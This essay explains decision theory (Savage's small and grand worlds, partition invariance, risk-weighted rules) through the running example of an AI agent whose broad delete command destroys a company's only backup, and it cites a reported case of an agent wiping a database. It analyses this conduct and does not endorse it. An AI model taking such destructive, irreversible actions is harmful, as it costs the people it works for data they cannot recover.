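# How an AI planner's coarse description of outcomes can hide catastrophic possibilities

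## Decisions, lists of outcomes and the ways a disaster can drop out

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Its standard method begins with a list of the possible actions, the circumstances that might hold, and the outcome of each action in each circumstance. No real list is complete. Most omissions make no difference to the choice, but occasionally the list leaves out a rare catastrophe, and then a reckless option can rank highest even if the arithmetic is correct. This can happen to people and to computer programs that plan, including AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can issue commands and read the results.

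### The parts of a decision

An *option* (many authors say *act*) is something the decision-maker can do. A *state* is a way the world might be, which the decision-maker does not control. An *outcome* is what results from taking a given option in a given state.

Suppose an AI agent has to free disk space on a company's server. It can clear a whole directory with one broad delete command, or it can use careful deletion, which is slower because the agent goes through the files and removes only those it has confirmed to be junk. There are two possible states: the directory holds the company's only backup, or it does not. If it does, the broad command destroys the backup and careful deletion leaves it intact. This example is invented, but agents have done comparable damage. Mallett (2026) reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* that one agent wiped a company's database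 in nine seconds.

Two kinds of number complete the description. A *probability* measures how likely a state or outcome is; many decision theorists read it as a degree of belief. A *utility* measures how good an outcome is by the decision-maker's own lights, on a scale whose units are arbitrary. Suppose the chance that the backup is in the directory is 1 in 1,000, and the utilities are these:

| Option | Backup is elsewhere (probability 0.999) | Only backup is in the directory (probability 0.001) | Expected utility |
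|---|---|---|---|
| Broad delete command | +10 | −50,000 | −40.01 |
| Careful deletion | +8 | +8 | +8 |

The last column holds the *expected utility* of each option, the average of its possible utilities with each one weighted by its probability. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o), where the sum runs over all the outcomes o and P_A(o) is the probability of o on the supposition that the decision-maker takes option A. For the broad command this comes to 0.999×10 − 0.001×50,000 = −40.01. Expected utility theory recommends the option with the highest figure, so the agent should delete carefully. (Decision theorists disagree about what P_A should mean when the choice is itself evidence about the state. Here the backup is where it is whichever command the agent picks, and the rival definitions agree.)

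Without the backup column, the broad command is worth +10 and careful deletion is still worth +8, so the recommendation reverses. The shortened table is still a well-formed decision problem with a correct solution, and nothing in it indicates that a column is missing.

The reversal holds by a wide margin. With these utilities, the broad command is better only if the chance of hitting the backup is below 2 in 50,010, or roughly 1 in 25,000, and the true chance is 25 times that.

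Choosing between actions can depend on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a walker who thinks rain is 60% likely and has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. If the utilities are 5 for being dry but encumbered, 0 for wet and 10 for dry and unencumbered, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 4. If they are 4, 2 and 8 instead, the three outcomes keep the same ranking, but leaving the umbrella at home is now better, with 4.4 against 4. In the same way, an agent that has recorded only that losing the backup is the worst outcome on the list does not know enough to choose. If the loss had a utility of −1,000 instead of −50,000, it would still be the worst outcome by far, but the broad command would be the right choice, with an expected utility of 8.99.

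### Small worlds and grand worlds

The two columns of the table form a *partition*, which puts every possibility into exactly one group, called a *cell*. Exactly one cell contains what is actually the case, so the probabilities of the cells add up to 1.

Each cell also covers many different situations. "Backup is elsewhere" applies whether the directory holds only old logs or a colleague's unfinished work. An entry like "disk space freed" is a *coarse outcome*, one item on the list that stands for many more detailed ones. Splitting a cell into more detailed cells is a *refinement*, and there is no obvious point where refining must stop.

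A decision can in principle be described in full, with every difference the decision-maker cares about. Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972), a founding text of modern decision theory first published in 1954, calls this the *grand world*, and calls a simplified version that ignores some of those differences a *small world*. Savage's example is a box of a dozen eggs, any of which may be rotten, so that the world has 2¹², or 4,096, states. Somebody who cares only about the one brown egg needs only two states, and "the brown egg is rotten" then covers 2,048 of the original 4,096. A smaller world of this kind arises, in Savage's words, "by neglecting some distinctions between states, not by ignoring some states outright".

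Thoma's *Decision Theory* explains a test, proposed by the philosopher James Joyce, for whether an outcome is described in enough detail. An outcome is still underspecified if adding some circumstance to it would make the decision-maker like it more or less. Hardly any real decision table passes this test. Thoma gives the example of choosing whether to spend a year living on a boat, with two states, seaworthy and not seaworthy. Thoma calls this table hopelessly underspecified because it matters a good deal whether the sailor will have enough money for the year, and exactly how much.

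Outcomes that look certain turn out to be gambles too. Savage describes a man choosing between buying a sedan, buying a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. The convertible is fragile and will be worth having only if he manages a long vacation somewhere warm, and he would buy neither car if he expected illness in the family to leave him short of money. The +10 in the disk-space table also stands for a gamble. It is somebody's rough average over the many ways an uneventful deletion might go, and that person may not have thought about the unfinished work.

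Small worlds can still be legitimate. Savage gave a consistency condition under which a small world can stand in for the grand one. He thought that people isolate manageable decisions from the rest of their lives all the time, mostly without trouble, and that nobody could plan even a picnic or a game of chess by considering every policy in every possible state.

### Why a planner has to simplify

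A *planner* is a person or program that chooses actions by considering where they might lead. In the textbook version, which *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) sets out, the planner has a starting state, a set of goal states, a set of actions available in each state, and a function giving the state that each action produces. A plan is a sequence of actions leading from the starting state to a goal state. This version has no uncertainty, because each action has exactly one known result in a given state.

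A planner acting under uncertainty usually cannot observe the state directly, so it works from a *belief*, a probability distribution over the states the world may be in, and revises the belief after each observation. *DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) describes how such a planner looks ahead. It builds a tree in which the current belief branches into every available action, and each action branches into every observation that might follow, and so on down to a chosen depth. The planner then works back up from the bottom, averaging over observations weighted by their probabilities and picking the best action at each choice point, until it has a value for each action it could take now.

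The problem is the size of the tree. With |A| actions, |Z| observations and a depth of D steps, the number of beliefs in it grows like |A|^D × |Z|^D. Five actions and four observations give 20 branches for one step, 3.2 million for five steps and about ten trillion for ten. The number of states also doubles with every additional yes-or-no fact. If the directory in the example holds a hundred files, and each either is or is not the only copy of something, there are more than 10³⁰ possible starting states.

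So planners stop searching early. In the worst case, the number of combinations facing the agent planner in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) doubles with every independent final action in the task. Eleven such actions give 2,048 combinations and twenty give over a million, and in the experiments each search ends after expanding 2,048 states. A language model may do no explicit search at all, and instead read a description of the task and write out a plan in one go. As *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026) points out, it then has to translate the problem and search it implicitly, often with too little computation. There may then be no written list of outcomes for anyone to inspect, even though the plan still depends on which possibilities the model took into account.

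### Four ways to lose the backup from the list

*Merging* is treating several different possibilities as one. For the broad command, the agent lists a single outcome, "disk space freed", which covers both the harmless case and the destroyed backup. It gives this outcome a value of +10, which is correct only for the harmless case.

*Pruning* is deleting a possibility from the list, usually because its probability is low. The agent notes the 1-in-1,000 chance, applies a rule that lets it ignore anything rarer than 1 in 100, and proceeds as if +10 were certain.

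A *sampling gap* is a possibility that is in the planner's model but not in any of the futures it simulated. The model gives the backup its correct probability of 1 in 1,000, but the agent estimates the value of the broad command from 500 simulated runs, and there is a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) that none of them includes the backup.

*Omission* means that a possibility was never put on the list. Neither the agent nor the people who built it considered that a backup might be in that directory.

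In all four cases the agent arrives at +10 and runs the command, but the cases are worth distinguishing because they leave different things behind. Merging outcomes, for example, does not necessarily lead to a bad decision. The agent's mistake was the value it gave the merged outcome. If it had given "disk space freed" the average value of everything the phrase covers, −40.01, it would have chosen correctly with only one outcome on its list.

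Pruning discards the state itself. Savage treats this separately from neglecting distinctions, and allows that it may be useful when a person regards certain states as virtually impossible. A one-in-a-thousand chance may well seem virtually impossible, but the backup contributes 0.001 × 50,000 = 50 units of expected loss, five times the most that the broad command could gain. A cutoff based only on probability ignores the size of that loss. A sampling gap is the easiest to fix, at least in principle, because the possibility is still in the model and more simulations would eventually produce it.

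When a planner omits an outcome, there is nothing to restore. *Decision Flexibility* (Chávez and Shachter, 1995) illustrates the problem with two imaginary advisers. A clairvoyant can answer any clear question of fact, such as how the next coin will land, but only about uncertainties the decision-maker has already defined. To learn about the others, the decision-maker would need a psychic, who could be asked an open question such as whether anything strange is about to happen. In the paper's example, missionaries are crossing a river with cannibals waiting on the banks. The planner allows for the cannibals, a snapped oar and a sudden storm, but the boat springs a leak in midstream and everyone drowns. Estimating the probability of a storm more carefully would not have helped, because the planner had never considered a leak.

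Merging and omission are harder to tell apart than the definitions suggest. If the agent writes only "disk space freed", the phrase covers the destroyed backup whether or not the agent ever thought of that outcome. It is merging if the agent had the distinction and neglected it, and omission if the agent never had it. Modica (1991), in *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*, disagrees with Savage on this point. Savage forms small worlds by dropping distinctions from a larger world, as though the larger world were there to consult. Modica's decision-maker includes every relevant aspect he is aware of, so his model lacks only the distinctions he does not have. He suspects that something is missing but cannot say what. Modica's account seems to describe most planning more accurately, whether by people or by machines.

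### Missing a risk and accepting one

A planner can also choose the broad command after considering that the backup might be in the directory. If the loss really were −1,000, the command would have an expected utility of 8.99, against 8 for careful deletion, and an agent that weighed the disaster could reasonably accept the risk. If the backup then turned out to be in the directory, that would be bad luck, and the decision would still have been sound.

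People constantly accept risks in this way, including the risk of death. Savage remarks that nobody who would cross a street to greet a friend can really consider death infinitely bad, though people sometimes speak of it that way. A pedestrian who crosses may have considered the risk of being hit by a car and accepted it, rather than overlooked it.

The command and the deleted files are the same in both cases, but raising the possible loss distinguishes them. If the loss rises from −1,000 to −10,000, the expected utility of the broad command falls to −0.01, and the agent that was accepting the risk switches to careful deletion. An agent that has pruned the backup state, or never had it, still computes +10 however large the loss becomes. The two cases therefore need different remedies. If an agent accepts risks that its owner would refuse, the owner can correct the utility it gives to a lost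 backup, but that correction has no effect on an agent that leaves the lost backup out of its calculation.

Assigning the wrong probability to a disaster is a separate fault. An agent that wrongly puts the chance of hitting the backup at 1 in 100,000 gets an expected utility of about 9.5 and runs the command. Its list of outcomes includes the disaster, so better evidence about where companies keep their backups could correct the estimate.

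A planner that simplifies on purpose is a harder case. Thinking takes effort, and Thoma notes that a decision-maker might reasonably rely on a small world even while fairly sure that the grand world would give a different answer, if the two answers are close enough in value and the small world saves enough effort. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, likewise expects a decision-maker with limited computing power to explore likely events more deeply than barely possible ones. An agent that ignores everything rarer than 1 in 100 may be following a sensible policy of this kind, and in a loose sense it has accepted whatever losses the policy leads to. But it has not accepted the loss of this backup in particular, because the −50,000 played no part in how it chose the cutoff or the command.

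## When a simplified decision gives the same answer as the full one

A planner can reach the same decision from a short list of outcomes as from a long one. Under expected utility theory, the ranking of options stays the same however the outcomes are grouped, as long as each group's utility is the average utility of the outcomes in it. Decision theorists call this property *partition invariance*. Some rival rules lack it, such as those that give extra weight to the worst results.

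### Grouping outcomes without changing the answer

Take an option A and sort its detailed outcomes into cells. The probability of a cell C, written P_A(C), is the sum of the probabilities of the outcomes in it. The utility of the cell is the average of their utilities, where each outcome's weight is its share of the cell's probability:

U_A(C) = Σ [P_A(o) / P_A(C)] × U(o), summing over the outcomes o in C.

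Multiplying both sides by P_A(C) gives

P_A(C) × U_A(C) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o).

So each cell adds the same amount to the expected utility as its members would separately. Summing over all the cells gives EU(A) again, however the outcomes are divided into cells.

In the disk-space example, the +10 for a harmless deletion was a rough average. Suppose it covers two situations. With probability 0.9, the directory holds only old logs, and the broad delete command is worth +12.2. With probability 0.099, the directory also holds a colleague's unfinished work, and the command is worth −10. With the remaining probability of 0.001, the command destroys the backup and is worth −50,000, as before.

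| How the agent groups the outcomes | Calculation | Expected utility of the broad command |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate outcomes | 0.9×12.2 − 0.099×10 − 0.001×50,000 | −40.01 |
| Logs and unfinished work together | 0.999×10 − 0.001×50,000 | −40.01 |
| Unfinished work and backup together | 0.9×12.2 − 0.1×509.9 | −40.01 |
| Everything together | 1×(−40.01) | −40.01 |

Careful deletion is still worth +8, so the agent should delete carefully on any of the four lists.

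The −509.9 in the third row is an average of two outcomes, neither of which has that value. The cell might be labelled "something useful was deleted", which means a loss of 10 units 99 times in 100 and a loss of 50,000 the other time. An agent that has to assign a value to that label will probably think of the usual case and write −10. The expected value of the broad command is then 0.9×12.2 − 0.1×10 = 9.98, which is higher than that of careful deletion. The agent therefore runs the command, even though it listed the loss of useful files and gave it the correct probability.

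The mistake equals the cell's probability times the difference between its typical value and its average, here 0.1 × 499.9 = 49.99. If the agent lumps everything into "disk space freed" and values it at its typical +10, the mistake is 50.01. Using a typical value is safe when the outcomes in a cell are all worth about the same, but not when a small part of the cell is far worse than the rest.

Partition invariance therefore concerns only how outcomes are grouped, and doesn't help find a cell's average. That usually requires listing the cell's contents, which the coarse outcome was meant to make unnecessary. There are exceptions, such as an insurer that can learn the average cost of a claim from its accounts without listing every kind of accident. But the accounts have to cover enough time to include the rare expensive claims, and an agent with records of 500 past cleanups probably has no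 record of a lost backup.

### The same phrase can need two utilities

The subscript in U_A(C) is necessary because the average depends on the option. "Disk space freed" describes the result of both commands, but its average is −40.01 after the broad command and +8 after careful deletion.

Suppose instead that the agent gives the phrase a single utility, the average over past cleanups, 99% of which were careful. That average is 0.99×8 − 0.01×40.01, or about 7.5. The agent now values the outcome of both options at 7.5, so it chooses the broad command if that is even slightly faster. The average counts every past cleanup at its true value, so the error comes from using one number for two options.

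Richard Jeffrey built this dependence into decision theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In Jeffrey's system options, states and outcomes are all propositions, meaning statements that may be true or false, and the utility of a proposition is the average utility of the ways it could come true. For an option A and any partition into cells C₁, C₂ and so on,

U(A) = Σ P(C_i | A) × U(A and C_i),

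where P(C_i | A) is the probability of the cell given that the agent takes the option. The formula has the same form for two cells as for two million, so nobody has to settle on the right level of detail before starting. Savage instead attaches utilities to outcomes whose value is supposed to be the same in every state, and a coarse outcome like "disk space freed" seldom qualifies.

Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) keeps the averaging but changes the probabilities. Jeffrey treats the choice as evidence about the world, while Joyce considers what it would cause, so their formulas can give different answers. Suppose agents hardly ever pick the broad command in a directory that holds a backup, perhaps because the file names deter them. Picking it is then evidence that no backup is there, and P(backup | broad command) might be only 1 in 100,000. But picking the command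 does not affect whether a backup is there, so the causal probability is still 1 in 1,000. The broad command scores about +9.5 under Jeffrey's formula and −40.01 under Joyce's.

Causal and evidential decision theory recommend different commands, yet each is partition invariant because it uses one set of probabilities throughout. An agent that mixed them would lose this invariance. If it used causal probabilities for the cells and evidential ones for the averages inside them, it would get −40.01 with the backup in its own cell and +9.5 with everything in a single cell. The example is contrived, but this mixture can easily arise when one part of a system estimates how good an outcome is and another estimates how likely it is.

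### When ignoring a case reverses the choice

Most planners don't have exact averages, so they need to know how much they can ignore. *Acting Upon Uncertain Beliefs*, a paper on when people may rely on what they believe, reports Joyce's view that anyone who makes a choice in a small world tacitly commits to the same preference under a more detailed description. We can calculate when an ignored case will break that commitment.

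Suppose a planner ignores a case that has probability p whichever option it takes. Outside that case, option A is better than option B by an average of g. Inside it, B is better than A by an average of G. The full comparison is

EU(A) − EU(B) = (1 − p)g − pG.

A planner that ignores the case considers only g and picks A. In the full decision, B is better whenever pG is greater than (1 − p)g.

For the two delete commands, g is 2 and G is 50,008. With p at 0.001, the left side is about 50 and the right side is about 2, so leaving out the backup column reversed the recommendation.

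The condition depends on the gap between the options, not on how bad the ignored case is. A fire that destroys the whole data center may be worse than the loss of one backup, but it destroys the files under either command. G is then zero, so the agent can leave fires off its list without harm. A planner that kept only the worst outcomes might mistakenly keep the fire and drop the backup.

Ignored cases also add up. Suppose there are five separate ways to lose something irreplaceable, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000 and a gap of 50,008. Each reduces the broad command's 2-unit advantage by about 0.5, which is too little to change the choice. Together they reduce it by about 2.5 and reverse the choice, so a planner that tests them one at a time would wrongly drop all five.

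In the main example of *Acting Upon Uncertain Beliefs*, Sarah is choosing a sandwich for her nephew Algernon. He may not like the tuna. He is allergic to peanuts, but she believes the other sandwich contains none. Suppose a sandwich he likes is worth 1, one he dislikes is worth 0, an allergic shock is worth −10,000, and he is as likely as not to enjoy the tuna. If Sarah treats her belief as certain, the other sandwich has the higher expected value by half a unit. By the reversal condition, the tuna becomes the better choice once the chance of peanuts exceeds about 1 in 20,000, so her belief can be reasonable and still be a bad one to rely on in this decision.

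The paper treats relying on the belief as a decision. Sarah can rely on it, which saves effort but risks a worse choice, or she can take the peanuts into account. To decide, she needs only a rough idea of how likely peanuts are and how much would be at stake. That seems right for Sarah, who knows about the allergy, but an aunt who had never heard of it would have no reason to question the belief.

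### Savage's microcosms

In section 5.5 of his book, Savage tried to say what a small world must be like before a person can safely treat it as a complete decision. He partitions the states of the grand world, and each cell becomes one state of the small world. A small-world outcome is a grand-world act, because its value still depends on how the rest of the world turns out, as the convertible's value depended on whether the vacation was warm.

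Savage also stipulates that the person ranks the options in the small world exactly as he ranks the grand-world acts they amount to. He therefore takes the small-world ranking from the grand-world one instead of working it out afresh from a short table.

Savage's theory rests on seven postulates, which require a person's preferences to be consistent. Anyone who satisfies them chooses as if maximizing expected utility, with definite probabilities and utilities that an observer could in principle work out from the choices. Savage calls a small world a *pseudo-microcosm* if a person's preferences in it satisfy the postulates. It is a real *microcosm* only if the resulting probabilities and utilities also agree with those of the grand world. Three of the postulates hold automatically in a small world, two because its ranking comes from the grand world and the third because Savage assumes it has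 only finitely many outcomes. He thought that enlarging the small world somewhat would usually be enough to satisfy the other four.

A pseudo-microcosm can fail to be a microcosm when the same outcome matters more in some cells than in others. Write E[u(c) | B_i] for the average grand-world utility of the small-world outcome c when the true state lies in cell B_i, and suppose that

E[u(c) | B_i] = a_i + b_i × v(c).

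Here v is a single scale of value for the outcomes. The number a_i measures how good the cell is anyway, and b_i, which is positive, measures how much difference the outcome makes there. An option that gives outcome c_i in cell B_i then has a grand-world expected utility of

Σ P(B_i) × a_i + Σ b_i × P(B_i) × v(c_i).

The first sum is the same for every option, so only the second affects the ranking. Dividing it by the total of all the b_i × P(B_i) turns it into an ordinary expected utility, with v as the utility and with these probabilities:

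Q(B_i) = b_i × P(B_i) / Σ b_j × P(B_j).

The person's choices are perfectly coherent, but an observer who worked out probabilities from them would get Q instead of P.

Savage reached the same result from the other end. He took any two outcomes, g and a better one h, and showed that the probability revealed by choices in a pseudo-microcosm must be

Q(B) = E(h − g | B) × P(B) / E(h − g).

This is the cell's true probability times the gap between the two outcomes inside the cell, divided by the gap between them overall. The ratio of the gaps is b_i if v is measured in overall expected utility. He also showed that overall expected utility always works as the utility scale in a pseudo-microcosm, which he found "somewhat surprising", so only the probabilities can be wrong.

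Suppose there is a 1-in-10 chance of a software release tomorrow. Free disk space is worth 90 units on a release day, when the servers are busy, and 10 on an ordinary day. An agent can set up a cleanup that runs only if there is a release, or one that runs only if there isn't. The first gains 0.1×90 = 9 units on average and the second gains 0.9×10 = 9, so the agent is indifferent between them. An observer whose list of outcomes has only "space freed" and "space not freed" would conclude that the agent thinks a release is as likely as not. In the formula, the overall gap is 18, so b is 90/18 = 5 for the release day and 10/18 for the ordinary day, and Q is one half for each.

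In Savage's own, more abstract example, the grand world is a square with sides of length 1. The true state is a point in the square, and equal areas are equally probable. The small world records only the point's distance from the left edge, and its outcomes are multiples of one prize whose value varies over the square. If the prize is worth twice that distance, for instance, choices about the prize imply a probability of three quarters that the point is in the right half, although the true probability is one half.

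This kind of misreading could lead an engineer to do real damage. The agent with the cleanups behaves as though a release had a probability of one half, and the engineer might correct that figure to the observed frequency of one in ten. If "space freed" keeps a single utility, the agent then values the ordinary-day cleanup nine times as highly as the other, although the two are equally good. Similarly, an agent's caution about a rare and dangerous cell may take the form of an inflated probability, and lowering that probability removes the caution unless somebody also adds the danger to the utilities.

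### Coherent choices inside a bad frame

Savage's person chooses correctly because his ranking comes from the grand world by definition. A planner that calculates its ranking from a table has no such guarantee. The agent described earlier, whose table contains only +10 for the broad command and +8 for careful deletion, maximizes expected utility over those outcomes. Its preferences therefore never run in a circle, and it wouldn't accept a set of bets that was sure to lose by its own calculations. A tester who checked its choices for consistency would find nothing wrong, yet the agent would still delete the backup. Such a test can reveal a fault, but passing it is no evidence that the list of outcomes is adequate.

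A real test would have to compare the small world with the grand one, and Savage stated the condition exactly. For any two outcomes f and f′ and any cell B with a positive probability,

E(f − f′ | B) = E(f − f′).

The difference in value between two outcomes has to be the same in every cell, which makes every b_i equal to 1. The release-day example doesn't meet this condition, since the difference is 90 in one cell and 10 in the other.

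Some cases clearly meet Savage's condition. In an ordinary lottery, the winning number affects a person's life only through the prize, so a thousand dollars is worth the same whichever number comes up. In few practical decisions does the value of an outcome depend so little on the details left out. Savage complained that his condition "seems incapable of verification without taking the grand world much too seriously". To find the average value of an outcome within a cell, somebody has to consider all the grand-world states in that cell, which the small world was meant to avoid.

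Savage saw one possible way out. An outcome whose value is the same in every grand-world state automatically satisfies the condition, and if a pseudo-microcosm had two such outcomes with different values, that would be enough to establish that it was a real microcosm. But nobody can know that an outcome's value is constant across the grand world without considering the grand world, which Savage said a conversation with Francesco Brambilla had forced him to recognize. He felt that the chance of being deceived by a pseudo-microcosm was remote, though he gave no argument for this, and he still called the lack of a usable test "ground for caution". The caution seems justified, since a busy server is enough to cause the problem in the release-day example.

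The trouble comes from the assumption that an outcome has the same utility in every state. *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016) notes that Savage later told the economist Robert Aumann that his discussion of small worlds showed he was aware of difficulties with this assumption. In the same correspondence, which Modica quotes, Savage wrote of an ultimate analysis of outcomes: "probably it does not exist and certainly threatens to be cumbersome".

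Later work has weakened the assumptions about constant outcomes. Savage's full theory needs, for every outcome, an imaginary act that produces it in every state. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, show how strange this is with Savage's example of a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook must be able to evaluate an act that makes a good six-egg omelet from five good eggs and a rotten one. Gaifman and Liu prove that two constant acts of different value are enough to assign utilities if each option has finitely many outcomes, and they argue that a realistic theory needs no more than that.

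This is a real gain, since a decision-maker no longer has to rank acts that would take a miracle to perform. It does not provide the missing test, and was not meant to. An act in their system is constant if it gives the same outcome in every state of the model. We still need the grand world to tell whether that outcome is worth the same across all the circumstances the model leaves out.

The condition can also fail because of other decisions. *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* argues that the postulates do not justify maximizing expected utility in one small world unless the gambles in different small worlds are independent of each other. Suppose two agents each clean a server holding a copy of the same records, and each has a 1-in-100 chance of destroying its copy. Losing one copy has a utility of 0, but losing both has a utility of −50,000.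 If the accidents are independent, "local copy destroyed" has an average utility of −500. If a shared bug causes both accidents, the average is −50,000. Each agent's table has the same two cells with the same probabilities in both cases, so it does not show whether losing the local copy is a minor problem or a disaster. According to the paper, someone who maximizes expected utility in the grand world may appear, within a single small world, to follow some other rule, such as one that allows for disappointment.

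### Where small worlds come from

Savage said he could not formulate criteria for selecting small worlds, and thought it might be a matter of judgment and experience. In his idealized view, a person's preferences already reflect the considerations left implicit, so spelling them out should not change the choice. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) holds that it often does, and that a decision-maker should expect to enlarge the model over time. The paper's view better describes an agent that calculates its preferences from a list.

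*Savage Revisited* (Shafer, 1986) argues that people construct small worlds, along with the probabilities and preferences they use inside them, rather than discovering them. On this view, an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy. It compares the decision to a gambler's in a game of pure chance such as roulette, where the rules fix what can happen and how likely it is. The analysis is persuasive to the extent that the real decision resembles such a game, and Shafer allows that other arguments are sometimes stronger. Deleting files on a company's server is not much like roulette, because no rule limits what the directory may contain. An argument like "do not delete what you cannot restore" may deserve more weight there than a calculation based on a doubtful list of outcomes.

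Constructing a simplified decision requires a standard for which possibilities are relevant, and Kim (2012), in *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge*, bases that standard on goals. Kim argues that no single coherent set of preferences can cover everything a person might care about, and that the goal adopted for a particular decision helps determine which possibilities count. This fits how people deliberate, but it is a risky way to avoid disasters because they are often side effects. If an agent's goal is to free disk space, that goal alone gives it little reason to check what else is in the directory. Someone would have to think of making the protection of other people's property part of the goal.

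Binmore keeps the Bayesian theory, in which people maximize expected utility and revise their probabilities as evidence comes in, but restricts it to small worlds. His definition of a small world, quoted in *Ambiguity aversion, modern Bayesianism and small worlds*, is stricter than Savage's. For him, a world is small only if the decision-maker has predicted and evaluated every potential surprise in advance. The two-column table for the delete commands describes a small world in Savage's sense, but in Binmore's sense the decision belongs to a large world unless the agent has considered everything the directory might hold.

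The restriction to small worlds is a useful warning against treating the theory as a complete account of rational choice, but it is less useful to the agent itself. An agent that has never thought of a backup will believe that it has evaluated every surprise and that its world is therefore small. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, look for conditions under which such an agent's limited picture would be adequate for the decision at hand.

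None of this shows that a planner would do better without probabilities. Greco (2023), in *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, makes this point against Conviction Narrative Theory, which holds that people facing deep uncertainty use narratives to help them choose. Greco says its proponents apply a double standard, because they fault probabilistic theories for failing on grand-world decisions but credit their own theory with successes on small-world ones. A story about how the cleanup will go, or a list of forbidden commands, can leave out the backup as easily as a table can.

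## Decision rules whose advice changes with the grouping

Expected utility theory weights a disaster only by its probability. Some people think a cautious planner should give extra weight to bad outcomes or count only the worst one. Most rules of this kind are not partition invariant, so their extra caution can disappear when a planner merges outcomes. Rules for ignoring tiny probabilities can fail when a planner splits outcomes instead, because each part of a disaster may then be improbable enough to ignore.

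### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) sets out a rule called *risk-weighted expected utility*, or REU. It starts with an option's worst outcome and adds the possible improvements one at a time. If the utilities in ascending order are u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, then

REU = u₁ + Σ r(P(u ≥ u_i)) × (u_i − u_{i−1}), summing from i = 2 to n.

P(u ≥ u_i) is the probability of getting at least u_i, and the *risk function* r turns that probability into a weight. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. Buchak's running example is r(p) = p², which gives a one-half chance of an improvement a weight of one quarter. Someone with this risk function, and utility proportional to money, would refuse a coin toss that could lose $100 or win $299.

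Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg give a simple example of how merging outcomes changes REU. A gamble has three equally likely outcomes, with utilities 0, 1 and 2. The chance of getting at least 1 is 2/3 and the chance of getting 2 is 1/3. The example squares these probabilities, so the REU is (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. Suppose we merge the lower two outcomes into one cell and value it at the REU of an even chance of 0 or 1, which is 1/4. The gamble now offers 1/4 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3, so its REU is 1/4 + (1/3)² × 7/4 = 4/9. If we instead give the cell its ordinary mean of 1/2, the REU is 2/3, which also differs from the original 5/9.

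Giving the cell a value of 3/8 would restore the original 5/9, but only in this gamble. If the cell had a probability of 1/2 instead of 2/3, with the same even chance inside it, the correct value would be 5/12. So an REU planner, unlike an expected utility planner, cannot work out a cell's value from its contents alone.

Merging can also reverse the choice between the two delete commands. Suppose losing the backup has a utility of −1,000, the case in which an agent maximizing expected utility could reasonably accept the risk. With r(p) = p², the broad command has an REU of −1,000 + 0.999² × 1,010 = 7.98. Careful deletion has an REU of 8, so the more cautious agent deletes carefully. But if that agent first merges everything the broad command might do into "disk space freed", valued at its correct mean of 8.99, it treats that value as certain and runs the broad command.

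### A sure thing that is not sure

Buchak accepts that REU is sensitive to grouping and restricts it to the grand world. Thoma and Weisberg argue that this restriction weakens the main case for the theory. Buchak answered them in *Replies to Commentators* (2017).

Their argument concerns a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. The table gives the four gambles and their REU with r(p) = p² and utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million.

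| Gamble | Prizes | REU, prizes only | REU, rest of life included |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million for certain | 1 | 0.887 |
| B | 1% nothing, 89% $1 million, 10% $5 million | 0.9901 | 0.900 |
| C | 90% nothing, 10% $5 million | 0.02 | −0.073 |
| D | 89% nothing, 11% $1 million | 0.0121 | −0.079 |

Most people prefer A to B, and many of them also prefer C to D. Expected utility theory rules out this combination because, in both choices, the riskier option raises the chance of getting nothing by 1 percentage point and replaces a 10% chance of $1 million with a 10% chance of $5 million. REU allows the combination, as the third column shows, and this is a large part of its appeal.

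The last column is Thoma and Weisberg's grand-world version. A millionaire can still fall ill or lose a lawsuit, so they replace each prize with a bell curve of utilities for the lives that might follow, centered on the prize's original utility with a standard deviation of 0.2. B now beats A, and REU recommends the same choices as expected utility theory. A was attractive because its outcome was certain, but in the grand-world version its outcome is uncertain too.

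The result depends on how uncertain the rest of life is. With a standard deviation of 0.1 and a slightly more cautious risk function, r(p) = p^2.05, the usual preferences return. But a person would then have to be certain, to more than twenty decimal places, that other misfortunes will not cancel out the benefit of the million. With a standard deviation of 0.2, Thoma and Weisberg searched risk functions of the form p^x and found none that restored those preferences.

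The first reply they consider is that people do think of the million as a sure gain, and that a decision-maker may choose how much detail matters. But in other decisions the same person will care about the details left out here, such as whether illness will stop them enjoying the money, so the theory's advice would change with the framing. The second reply is that a million dollars makes the rest of life less risky. Giving richer outcomes narrower curves (0.4, 0.2 and 0.1) still leaves B ahead of A, and the combinations that put A ahead need rather extreme caution and very specific numbers. This reply would also explain the preference for A by long-term financial security, whereas people seem to be drawn to A because the prize is guaranteed.

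Thoma and Weisberg also draw a practical conclusion from Buchak's observation that, on plausible assumptions, people who maximize REU and people who maximize expected utility make nearly the same choices in the grand world. A planner that has to use a short list would do better with expected utility, which is partition invariant, even if REU is the correct theory. This seems right as long as the list's averages are accurate.

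### The average of the worst cases

*Conditional value at risk*, a common measure in finance and engineering, is the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1% or 0.1%. The other outcomes don't affect it, so a high chance of a modest gain cannot make up for a small chance of ruin.

Suppose a cell contains +10 with probability 0.999 and −10,000 with probability 0.001, and a planner judges options by the average of their worst 0.1%. When the two outcomes are listed separately, that average is −10,000, so the planner would choose a sure loss of 1 over this gamble. The mean of the cell is 0.999×10 − 0.001×10,000 = −0.01. If the planner merges the outcomes at that mean, the worst 0.1% also averages −0.01, and it would choose the gamble.

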